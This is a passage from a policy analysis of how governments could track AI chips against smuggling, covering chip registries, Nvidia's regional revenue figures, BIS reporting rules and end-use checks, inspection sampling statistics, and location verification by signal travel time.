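Nuclear inspectors use the same identity. The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a running account of its uranium and plutonium and regularly measures what is there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the accounts and takes its own measurements. It calls the difference between the recorded and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". Shavit suggests that an international consortium could monitor the chip supply chain for governments, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants for its member states.

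Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they can be counted exactly and each has its own identifier. Plutonium often passes through a plant as a liquid or powder, and every measurement has some error. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements were off by 1%, its records could be wrong by 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. If a careful count of chips comes up one short, either the records are wrong or a chip is missing, and inspectors know which chip to look for.

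AI chips are harder to track than nuclear material. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that manufacturers produce millions of AI chips a year, that people can easily carry them, and that they have a wide range of civilian uses. Most nuclear material sits in a limited number of specialised plants, and, unlike chips, it gives off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border.

Shavit's nuclear analogy also doesn't hold for how chips are used. It starts from the fact that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but an inspector can tell the two products apart by taking a sample. A chip looks the same whether it has trained a dangerous model or run a shopping website. A customer can also rent a chip on another continent within minutes, whereas nobody can use plutonium remotely. A complete nuclear account is therefore good evidence that nobody has diverted material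 to a weapon, but a complete chip account would still not show what the chips had been doing.

Finally, a bomb takes about as much plutonium today as it did fifty years ago, so the IAEA can keep the same threshold. The number of chips that would matter, however, changes with each hardware generation and each improvement in algorithms. The IAEA also works under a treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, while no comparable agreement obliges countries to declare their chips.

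### Nvidia's sales in Singapore

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US financial regulator, states that customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, of its $130.5 billion revenue in the year to 26 January 2025. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue, or less than $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion worth of products billed to Singapore went somewhere else. Nvidia says that customers use Singapore "to centralize invoicing" and that the products almost always ship to other places.

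Multinational companies often handle their invoices in one office, so the difference is not evidence of smuggling. The auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, concluded that the accounts were fair in all material respects. But a financial auditor checks that the company has recorded its revenue properly, and that hardly depends on which building the chips ended up in.

In late 2025 Nvidia began to sort its revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, and Nvidia recalculated the earlier year on the new basis:

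| Revenue, fiscal 2025 ($ billion) | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | not listed |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |

Both columns cover the same sales in the same year, but China's figure is $7.9 billion higher in the second. Companies headquartered in China must therefore have been billed for at least that much at addresses outside the country. The new basis is more useful for export control, where the buyer's parent company can matter. But Singapore no longer appears in the table, and neither column shows where the goods arrived. Both columns also include gaming products and networking equipment, so the figures cannot be converted directly into a number of AI chips.

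Nvidia must hold better records than these, since it could work out how much it had shipped to Singapore. But even a shipping address may belong to a server assembler. To follow a chip to its final owner, a registry would need to record the billing address, delivery address, buyer's ultimate parent and end user separately, and update them after each resale.

### Reporting duties so far

The United States already collects serial numbers for some other exports. Under BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*, part of the export regulations, a company that sends certain high-performance computers to a listed group of countries must report each shipment by the end of the following month. The report includes the serial numbers, the end user's name and address, the carrier, and the air waybill or bill of lading number. Exporters of some thermal cameras report serial numbers and recipients twice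 a year. These rules show that reporting the first export is practical, but neither requires the buyer to report a later sale.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a different kind of duty, aimed at large computing clusters. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) explains that American companies would have to tell BIS every quarter about any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds in President Biden's executive order, including those planned for the next six months. A cluster would count only if fast links connected its machines. After each report, companies would have 30 days to answer questions from BIS. Once a company had reported, it could stop only after declaring no such activity for seven further quarters.

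The cluster threshold corresponds to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The proposal would have given the government a short list of the largest clusters, but no information about the smaller buyers and resellers who appear in smuggling cases. Violators could be fined up to $10,000, less than the price of one H100, and imprisoned for up to a year.

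In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, urged BIS to turn the proposal into a registry. Chipmakers would report large purchases, data centres would report the models and numbers of their chips, owners would report large resales, and AI developers would report the hardware they had trained on. BIS could then compare the reports. If a chipmaker reported selling 30,000 chips to a cloud company that declared only 25,000, officials could ask the cloud company about the other 5,000.

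BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. Before the revocation, the Commerce Department had collected some such information through a mandatory survey of companies.

A duty on chip factories took effect under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due diligence rule. BIS issued it in response to companies that had asked how to confirm that a chip was below the export-control thresholds. The foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry can show otherwise or the designer has a recognised status. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster.

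The reporting duty concerns "authorised" designers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that neither the designer nor its ultimate parent's headquarters can be in Macau, or in China or another arms-embargoed country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry the information BIS wants. Since April 2026, designers have kept this status for only 180 days after applying for full approval.

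For each authorised designer that buys restricted chips, the foundry sends BIS:

- the designer's name, address and contact person
- a completed customer vetting form
- the name of each product, and its model number if known
- the quantity sold during the quarter.

Each report is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter. BIS might therefore not learn of a sale on 1 May until 30 August.

The vetting form is in some ways the most important part. In its *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*, which was still in the regulations in August 2026, BIS says it is concerned about companies that seek advanced foundry services to get around the controls. Huawei's alleged purchases from TSMC, which CSIS describes, are an example.

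The foundry reports are of limited use for a registry because they give quantities but no serial numbers, and they cover the sale from foundry to designer, which comes before any sale to a user. Foundries may leave out sales to authorised designers that BIS has already approved. BIS therefore learns most about newer and less familiar customers, which makes sense for catching front companies. But it cannot calculate the world's production of AI chips by adding up the reports.

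### Cost, confidentiality and false entries

Storing a few million new entries a year would be cheap, and manufacturers already keep much of the information. Verifying who the buyers are and pursuing late or inconsistent reports would be expensive, especially abroad. Convergence Analysis described BIS as severely underfunded and noted that the president could order the agency to create a registry but would usually need Congress to fund it. Al Ramiah and colleagues think poorer countries would need outside money and technical help.

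This cost depends mostly on how many owners the registry covers. Data-centre operators buy most AI chips, and Shavit considers them well suited to reporting transfers because they already manage expensive equipment. Exempting individual buyers would remove many small entries while losing little coverage, provided that officials watched for anyone buying through many individuals.

Companies have a stronger complaint about confidentiality. A registry would reveal how many chips an AI developer owns and when it bought them, which competitors would like to know. A government running a national registry could restrict access to enforcement officials and publish only totals. An international registry would be harder to accept because rival governments would learn about one another's computing capacity.

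Cryptography could reduce the exposure. Shavit suggests that developers give inspectors a hash of their training records, which is a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. An owner could do the same with its list of chips, and reveal individual entries only when inspectors picked them. Inspectors could then confirm that the owner had not edited the list since submitting the hash, but not that the list was true or complete, and they would still need to know the total number of chips.

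Convergence Analysis argues that registration would do little harm to innovation because it does not restrict what anyone may buy or build. That is true of the registry itself, but the same report presents registration as groundwork for later measures, including limits on how much compute an organisation may have. Companies that oppose such limits therefore have a reason to oppose the registry too.

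False entries are the most serious problem. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* gives a current example. Exporters of H200 chips to China must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. BIS has no reliable way to check either statement, and exporters have a strong incentive to make both. IAPS considers the claim about delays somewhat easier to test, because American customers whose orders are late have a reason to complain. Nobody has a similar reason to report how a foundry allocates its capacity.

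Likewise, a registry entry is more credible if two parties with opposing interests have both reported it. An honest buyer, for example, will not accept responsibility for 200 chips that never arrived. A refundable deposit could strengthen the incentive to keep entries accurate, because an owner with $1,500 at stake on each $30,000 chip would lose money by letting them go out of date.

Manufacturer reports and chip registries fail when buyer and seller cooperate to deceive. In the Super Micro case, the Southeast Asian company allegedly posed as the end user, so the seller's report and the buyer's confirmation would have matched in a registry. Only an on-site check of the entries, of the kind Shavit and CNAS both recommend, could have exposed the deception. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that without credible verification, a chain-of-custody system risks becoming "symbolic rather than operational".

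A registry would still have made that scheme riskier. The Southeast Asian company would have accepted responsibility for thousands of chips, each listed by serial number. If police later seized one of those chips in China, or a technician there sent one back for repair, its serial number would identify the company at once, and officials could demand to see the rest. Convergence Analysis predicts that a global registry would immediately reduce smuggling. Nobody has tested this, and smugglers might replace their shell companies more often. But each new company would have to pass an identity check before receiving any chips.

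### Ownership, location and use

Of the five things governments want to know, a registry would show the most about who owns the chips. It would list the last declared owner of every registered chip and the total number of chips registered to each company. For export control, it would also have to record each owner's ultimate parent company. Companies would have to declare changes in their own ownership too, because the sale of a subsidiary could put thousands of chips under a new parent without any chip transfer to report.

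The evidence would be strongest for chips that large companies bought directly from the manufacturer. It would weaken with each resale, because each new owner could make a mistake or lie. Officials could rank owners by the strength of the evidence and look first at recently founded companies with large holdings, or at those whose purchases are out of proportion to their known data centres.

The declared location is much weaker evidence. It records where the owner said the chip would be on the day of the report, and the entry does not change if someone moves the server across a border. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that software could flag a chip registered to one laboratory but reporting activity from another region. That would be useful, but the warning would come from the chip's own data, not from the registry.

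Declared use is even weaker evidence, because a cloud company can truthfully register 10,000 chips for commercial rental and have a hundred different customers the following month. The registry could include large rentals, but an entry would identify the customer without showing what the customer was computing. A customer could fine-tune a translation model in the morning and begin training a far more dangerous model in the afternoon, on the same chips and under the same contract.

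## Audits and other inspections

An inspector can confirm a registry entry independently of the chip's owner by finding the chip in the building the owner declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that governments could start physical inspections immediately if inspectors have access to the data centres.

### From selection to written finding

The closest existing procedure is the end-use check, in which an official visits a buyer to confirm that an exported item's location and use match what the exporter declared. BIS does a few of these checks before it grants a licence, to find out whether the buyer is genuine. The rest are post-shipment verifications, done after the goods have left the United States.

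The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. A BIS analyst searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and tries to get the invoice and air waybill from the exporter. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an export control officer arranges the visit with the US embassy. The officer visits the site, collects evidence and recommends a rating. The analyst records the result, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

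Suppose a cloud company has declared 8,000 AI chips in 1,000 servers. The inspector counts all the servers, then picks some at random and checks their serial numbers against the declared list. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald recommends this combination of a full count and a closer look at a few machines.

A matching label does not prove that a working chip is present. In the Super Micro case, cameras recorded two brokers preparing replica servers for an inspection. To check for replicas, the inspector can ask the operator to switch a server on and list the chips inside. If the registry holds a public key for each chip, the inspector can also ask the chip to sign a random number, which a replica cannot do. Opening the casing takes longest and interrupts the customer's work, but it is the only option if a server won't start.

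Checking that listed chips are present reveals missing chips but not undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors also need to pick chips on the floor and look them up on the list.

If three of the selected chips are absent, the operator may say they are at a repair depot. The inspector asks for the depot's receipt and, ideally, has a colleague check the serial numbers there. BIS gives a "favourable" rating if everything is in order and an "unfavourable" one if there are signs of diversion or another violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access or the officer could not find it. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, BIS is supposed to put the company on an internal watch list. It should also open an investigative lead after an unfavourable rating, and it may add an unverified company to its public Unverified List.

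BIS has often failed to document its checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 (US fiscal years end in September) and found that 111 had no supporting documents in BIS's database. For seven of them, analysts could not find any documents, not even the officer's report. BIS had also failed to put 15 of 94 unverified companies on the watch list, and it took almost two years to add one of the others.

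### Officials, private auditors and sellers

BIS can punish violations its officers find, but it has few officers, so other Commerce Department staff make some of the checks. They work for the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports. In a report on firearms exports, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that BIS could not be sure these staff were qualified and impartial.

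Grunewald proposes that importers of AI chips hire private auditors accredited by BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies and manufacturers could all apply, and BIS would approve their audit plans and penalise any that didn't follow them. No such accreditation system existed when IAPS reviewed the options in July 2026. Grunewald estimates that BIS would need only 6 to 14 staff, because the number of private auditors would grow with the number of chips. But importers would be hiring their own auditors, and may prefer a firm that finds few problems. BIS could reduce this problem by re-inspecting some sites itself.

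Sellers also check on chips after shipping them. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would continue its own post-shipment verifications, in which it visits customers to confirm that its products are still in permitted places. Nvidia knows which chips it sold and can stop supplying a customer that turns its inspectors away, but it loses a customer if it finds diversion. Its announcement does not give the number of visits or their results, so outsiders cannot judge how well the visits work. Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer chips on site at Megaspeed than Megaspeed had imported, yet Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no evidence against Megaspeed.

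### Video and mail-in inspections

In a video inspection, the auditor watches a live feed and tells someone at the site where to point the camera and which server to open. IAPS considers this cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, for instance with AI-generated video. Unpredictable instructions make staging harder. The auditor still sees only what the camera shows, and footage of a row of servers gives little indication of whether they are in Malaysia or China.

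In a mail-in inspection, the auditor picks serial numbers and the owner sends those chips to a laboratory. Technicians there can examine a chip more closely than an inspector in a data centre and look for signs of tampering. But the owner has to take servers apart, which is impractical for more than a few chips. Receiving a chip also shows only that the owner can still get hold of it, not where it was before.

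### How many chips to check

Suppose that 2% of the chips on a list are missing and inspectors check chips at random. Each pick has a 98% chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that *n* picks all do so is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, that number must be no more than 5%:

**0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3**

Inspectors must therefore check 149 chips. That number depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the stock, which hardly matters. A list of 1,000 chips requires 138 checks, and a list of 10 million requires 149.

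| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If inspectors look for 149 randomly chosen chips and find them all, they can be 95% confident that less than 2% of the stock is missing. In a stock of a million, that could still be almost 20,000 chips.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The list is complete. Inspectors cannot draw a chip that nobody declared.
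- Every chip on the list is equally likely to come up, and the owner cannot predict which ones will.
- Inspectors always recognise a gap. If a replica or a false excuse fools them half the time, they need 299 checks instead of 149.
- Nobody moves chips while the inspection is under way.

The 149 checks work equally well if the missing chips all come from a few sites, provided that inspectors draw from the whole list. But if a million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, a random draw of 149 will send inspectors to nearly 140 of them. It is much cheaper to visit five sites and check 30 chips at each. That is also about 150 checks, but the chance of finding a gap now depends on where the 20,000 missing chips came from:

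| Where the chips are missing | Chance that five visits find a gap |
|---|---|
| 20 from each of the 1,000 sites | 95% |
| 500 from each of 40 sites | 18% |
| All 1,000 from each of 20 sites | 10% |

In the last case, inspectors would have to visit 138 sites to restore the 95% chance. Checking more chips at the same five sites would not help. Smuggling through shell companies probably resembles this case more than the first, because a company that exists only to divert chips has no reason to keep most of them.

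Inspectors are more likely to detect diversion if they go more often to sites with many chips. Grunewald estimates that, with this approach, about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. That is 420 visits in six months, so the estimate relies on most chips being in a few hundred large data centres. Small sites would still need some visits, or smugglers would have a reason to prefer them. Grunewald puts the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 a visit, which seems low for inspections that involve foreign travel.

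### What BIS can cover

BIS has recently expanded its staff abroad from a very low base.

| Fiscal year | Officers abroad | End-use checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 11 | 2,988 over the two years |
| 2024 | – | more than 1,400 |
| 2025 | 11 or 12 | 1,840 |
| 2026 | 25 (July) | – |

The two counts for 2025 come from Kamlager-Dove's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), which proposes requiring at least 30 officers, and Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). According to Kamlager-Dove, dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them. When Grunewald wrote, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Singapore and Malaysia.

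The figure of 25 comes from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that the president's budget request would raise the number of "enforcement officials stationed overseas" from 25 to 65. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* describes the 40 extra posts as being for export control officers, so the existing 25 probably are too, though some may have been vacant. Kessler said that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

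The 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 took place in 73 countries, and all but 54 were post-shipment verifications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers abroad made about 88% of the checks, roughly 140 per officer. At Grunewald's rate of 70 inspections a month per million chips, 1,840 a year would cover about 2.2 million AI chips if BIS checked nothing else. But BIS also has to check everything from machine tools to firearms, and Grunewald thinks it makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

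The most detailed results are for the 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 of them favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). BIS argued to the auditors that this showed the checks were effective, since almost a fifth found a violation or a company whose legitimacy it could not establish. But BIS had picked shipments that looked suspicious, so the rate of such findings for exports in general is probably lower. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that analysts chose targets inconsistently. One analyst looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years.

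The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports. BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its authority or pose little risk. The objection is fair, but it does not explain why 99 of the 642 cases were still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of those checks, and its managers learned of this only from the auditors.

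### Surprise and scheduled visits

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises a bill that would accept "periodic" on-site audits as one way to verify where chips are. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows when auditors will arrive could move incriminating items out first. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones.

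By the time of an inspection, a smuggler has usually already moved the chips and needs the building to look full. Advance notice of the inspection gives the smuggler time to borrow equipment or build replicas. Checking serial numbers and signatures makes both harder, so a scheduled visit can still be useful if the inspector doesn't reveal which chips will be checked until arrival.

Surprise visits also remove the safe period after each inspection. If inspectors come every March, a company that ships its chips out in April has 11 months before anyone looks. If they instead have a one-in-twelve chance of coming in any given month, there is a 41% chance of a visit within six months, but also a 35% chance of no visit in a whole year. Combining one scheduled visit a year with occasional surprise visits would avoid both problems.

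Scheduled visits are practical because a full count takes days and staff must be available to open cages and operate the servers. BIS notifies the government or the company beforehand partly because American officials have no general right to enter a building in another country.

### Consent and access

Inspectors abroad need permission from the host government as well as the company. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that countries may see on-site inspections as intrusive and a threat to privacy and sovereignty. An exporter can include a right of inspection in its sales contract, but the contract does not bind the host government. When the inspector general recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, BIS refused, partly because the number depends on whether its officers can get access.

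The company may also hesitate to admit inspectors, because a data centre holds its customers' data and its layout may be a trade secret. Inspectors can limit the intrusion by asking only for chip identities and not the data the chips process. Some governments might also accept private auditors more readily than American officials.

If a company refuses entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot conclude that the company diverted anything, but BIS can make future exports to it harder. The United States can also put pressure on governments. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS said it would consider import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Such threats work best on countries that want more American chips. China has less to lose, because the United States already restricts what it can buy.

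### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities have also followed some shipments without telling the buyer, using the hidden location trackers mentioned earlier. Reuters disclosed the practice in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge of it, but could not establish how often it happened or which agencies took part. Reason's summary of the report lists BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI as possible participants.

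Dell said it did not know of any government trackers in its shipments, while Super Micro and the chip designer AMD declined to comment. Nvidia said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." This statement does not rule out that someone else put a device in the packaging. According to Reason, the authorities would need a warrant or the company's consent to do so.

A hidden tracker can follow a shipment from seller to data centre, while the chips are switched off and inspectors have no site to visit. If a shipment for Malaysia turns up in Shenzhen, investigators learn the route and can look for the people involved. But the tracker shows only where the package is, and the chips may no longer be inside. It also doesn't show where a chip is years later. Trackers are therefore more useful for building a criminal case than for keeping a registry up to date.

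### After the inspectors leave

A careful inspection on 1 June establishes that the chips on the inspector's list were in a particular building that day. Leases, invoices and interviews can add good evidence of who owned and operated them. If the inspector checked a sample, the inspection gives only a probability that the other chips were there.

If inspectors visit a site once a year, their latest finding is on average six months old. The owner could load the servers onto a lorry the day after an inspection, and the three weeks of shipments alleged in the Super Micro case would fit between two annual visits. The owner could also sell the company, or rent the chips to a new customer abroad without moving them.

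Nuclear inspectors leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. Seals would be less practical in a data centre, where technicians regularly open servers for repairs, and operators might object to cameras near their customers' equipment. IAPS suggests using signal timing to monitor chips between visits, and sending an inspector or asking for a video when something looks wrong. Visits would still be necessary for chips in storage and for data centres with no outside connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, presents periodic on-site audits as the option for the offline data centres.

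## Locating a chip by signal travel time

Ping-based location verification, also called delay-based verification, narrows down where a chip can be by timing messages between the chip and trusted servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly near it. A check takes seconds and requires no travel, so officials could run one every day in the months between inspections.

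Brass and Aarne described how to locate AI chips by signal travel time in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). An implementation plan with the same title builds on their study and adds practical detail from interviews with seven professors who work on networks and security.

### One exchange, step by step

The exchange uses the secret key inside each chip and the matching public key that a registry could hold. One of the trusted servers, called a landmark server, runs the check:

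1. The landmark sends the chip a large random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives.
4. The landmark uses the public key to confirm that this particular chip signed this particular number.

The owner can't predict the number, so it can't prepare an answer in advance or reuse an old one. Another computer near the landmark can't sign the number itself because it lacks the chip's key. It could forward the number to the chip and return the signature, but the extra distance would delay the reply. The landmark times the reply with its own clock, so the result doesn't depend on the chip's clock.

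Most AI chips cannot handle an internet connection themselves, so the ordinary processor in the same server relays their messages. According to the implementation plan, this processor must not be able to copy the chip's key or sign messages on the chip's behalf. The owner also has to let the messages through its firewall.

### From time to distance

The signal travels to the chip and back, so the landmark halves the time:

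**distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for 100 km of distance in fibre, or 150 km in a vacuum. The measured time also includes the time the chip spends signing, so the calculated limit overstates how far away the chip could be.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that its owner has registered in southern Malaysia. If the reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km (200 × 3 ÷ 2) at the speed of light in fibre, or 450 km at its speed in a vacuum. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away.

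| Round-trip time | Limit in fibre | Limit in a vacuum | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal travelled faster than light in fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes, including all of southern China |

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply can have causes other than distance. The 40-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen, or from a Malaysian data centre with a congested connection. An owner can also delay a reply on purpose, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast enough reply can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but a slow one doesn't prove that its owner sent it there.

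This makes a deadline more useful than an estimated position. Hainan is 2,000 km from the Singapore landmark, so officials could clear any chip that answers in less than 20 milliseconds if they assume the signal went through fibre, or in less than about 13 milliseconds if they want to allow for faster links. Brass and Aarne cite an experiment in which deliberate delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Such delays can mislead a system that estimates positions, but they only make a chip more likely to miss a deadline.

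The choice between the two speeds matters because some signals, such as radio and laser links, travel faster than light in fibre. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) says it is "physically impossible" to make a chip look closer than it is. This is strictly true only if the landmark calculates distance using the speed of light in a vacuum. GeoComply sells location technology and would probably benefit from a mandate.

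### The Osaka example

Brass and Aarne tested the idea using real network timings and two imaginary chips. In their scenario, a Japanese company buys both chips, installs the first in Tokyo and sells the second to a restricted company in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka.

Messages from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way. Signals in fibre travel 200 km per millisecond, so the first chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka. No part of China is that close, so the chip passes. Part of North Korea is, but Brass and Aarne think a chip there could hardly reply so fast, given the country's poor connections. Messages from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, for a limit of 4,848 km. The second chip could therefore be in China, and officials would investigate.

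If the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip is about 1,400 km. Shanghai is just inside that distance, so the honest owner would fail the test too. Brass and Aarne tried this stricter assumption on other real timings in a rough trial, and think such false alarms might occur in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for the first chip, since a reply from the same city should take only a millisecond or two.

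The number of landmarks needed therefore depends on the distance to the nearest restricted country. Brass and Aarne suggested a few each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each major city or small region would need its own. They expected several dozen to be enough worldwide. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) also mentions fewer than 500 for good accuracy worldwide. Ruling out China takes fewer landmarks than finding out which city a chip is in.

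Brass and Aarne think the method would deter companies that badly want to avoid being caught, and probably most shell companies, which would have to keep their false locations consistent all the time. A government that doesn't mind discovery could still get around it, at some expense. Brass and Aarne compare the method to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

### Noise and false alarms

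Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one of Brass and Aarne's examples, a message travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. In another, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. At 100 km per millisecond, a reply that took 356 milliseconds could have come from up to 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the reply could have come from anywhere.

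*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists two resulting technical problems: converting a delay into a distance, and combining the distances from several landmarks. The implementation plan proposes three ways to improve the results.

Each landmark times about 20 replies from the chip and keeps the fastest. Congestion can only add time, so if the replies take between 3 and 45 milliseconds, the 3-millisecond reply is the best evidence of where the chip is.

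Second, the landmarks time messages to one another. Because the distances between them are known, these times show how distance relates to delay on the local network. The plan uses a curve that about 95% of the measured distances fall below. For example, if landmarks that replied in 10 milliseconds were nearly always within 600 km, the system could use 600 km as the limit for a chip with the same delay, instead of the 1,000 km that fibre allows. The smaller limit is based on ordinary traffic rather than physics, so about one measurement in twenty will exceed it. A chip could also be beyond the limit if its owner has a private line that is faster than the public internet.

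Third, the system repeats the check over hours or days and flags a chip only if the results stay suspicious. This helps with temporary congestion, but not when the network always sends traffic the long way round, as it seems to between Seoul and Shanghai. Fixing that requires a closer landmark.

With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap, which narrows the area. The plan cites earlier studies that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. It describes this as the median error for the European study, so half of that study's estimates were further off. An error of 100 km is small enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Taiwan's west coast from the Chinese coast opposite.

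Even a low rate of false alarms would be a burden. If officials checked a million chips and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate, more than five times the number of end-use checks BIS made in fiscal 2025. But chips in the same data centre share a connection and tend to fail the check together, so a few calls to data-centre operators could clear thousands of them.

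A LessWrong post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, suggests a way to distinguish congestion from movement. The landmark sends an ordinary ping to the server's network address as well as a challenge that the chip must sign. Congestion slows both replies. If the ordinary ping takes 8 milliseconds and the signed reply takes 9, the chip is probably at that address. If the signed reply later takes 35 milliseconds while the ping still takes 8, the extra delay is between the address and the chip, which suggests that the chip has moved. According to the post, an owner could slow down the ordinary pings from the start to hide a later move, so the landmark would need to compare them with pings to other machines nearby.

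### Prototypes and measurements

Developers have built a working prototype for Nvidia's H100, though IAPS describes it as rudimentary. The prototype used ordinary rented Google servers as landmarks, according to Transformer. It shows that a chip already on the market can take part in the exchange, but not how often a full system would make mistakes.

In December 2025, news reports revealed that Nvidia had built its own version. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* explains that the software times messages to servers that Nvidia runs. An Nvidia official said it locates chips about as well as other internet-based services. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips. Customers decide whether to install it, as The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* notes, so a smuggler could leave it out.

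The most detailed measurements come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs from cloud providers and tested whether a customer could confirm the provider's claimed location. They used public measuring devices with published positions as landmarks, drew a circle around each using the speed of light in fibre, and checked whether the claimed site and a set of false sites around the world lay inside all the circles.

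| Test | Landmarks with timings | Smallest circle (radius) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Accepted Sofia, but also Reykjavik |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites rejected |
| B200 | 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites rejected |

The improvement came from having a landmark close by. The nearest landmark to the B200 received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km regardless of how many other landmarks take part. In the Sofia test the best limit was 3,168 km, so the result was accurate only to the continent. It still ruled out New York, Mumbai and seven other distant cities. Records of which company ran the network then distinguished Sofia from Reykjavik.

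One of the 169 devices in the B200 test reported a reply in less than a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered position. That position was probably wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded the device. A landmark with a wrong registered position could clear a smuggled chip or cast suspicion on an honest owner. ASF and GeoComply suggest having landmarks regularly measure signal travel times to one another, which would expose such errors.

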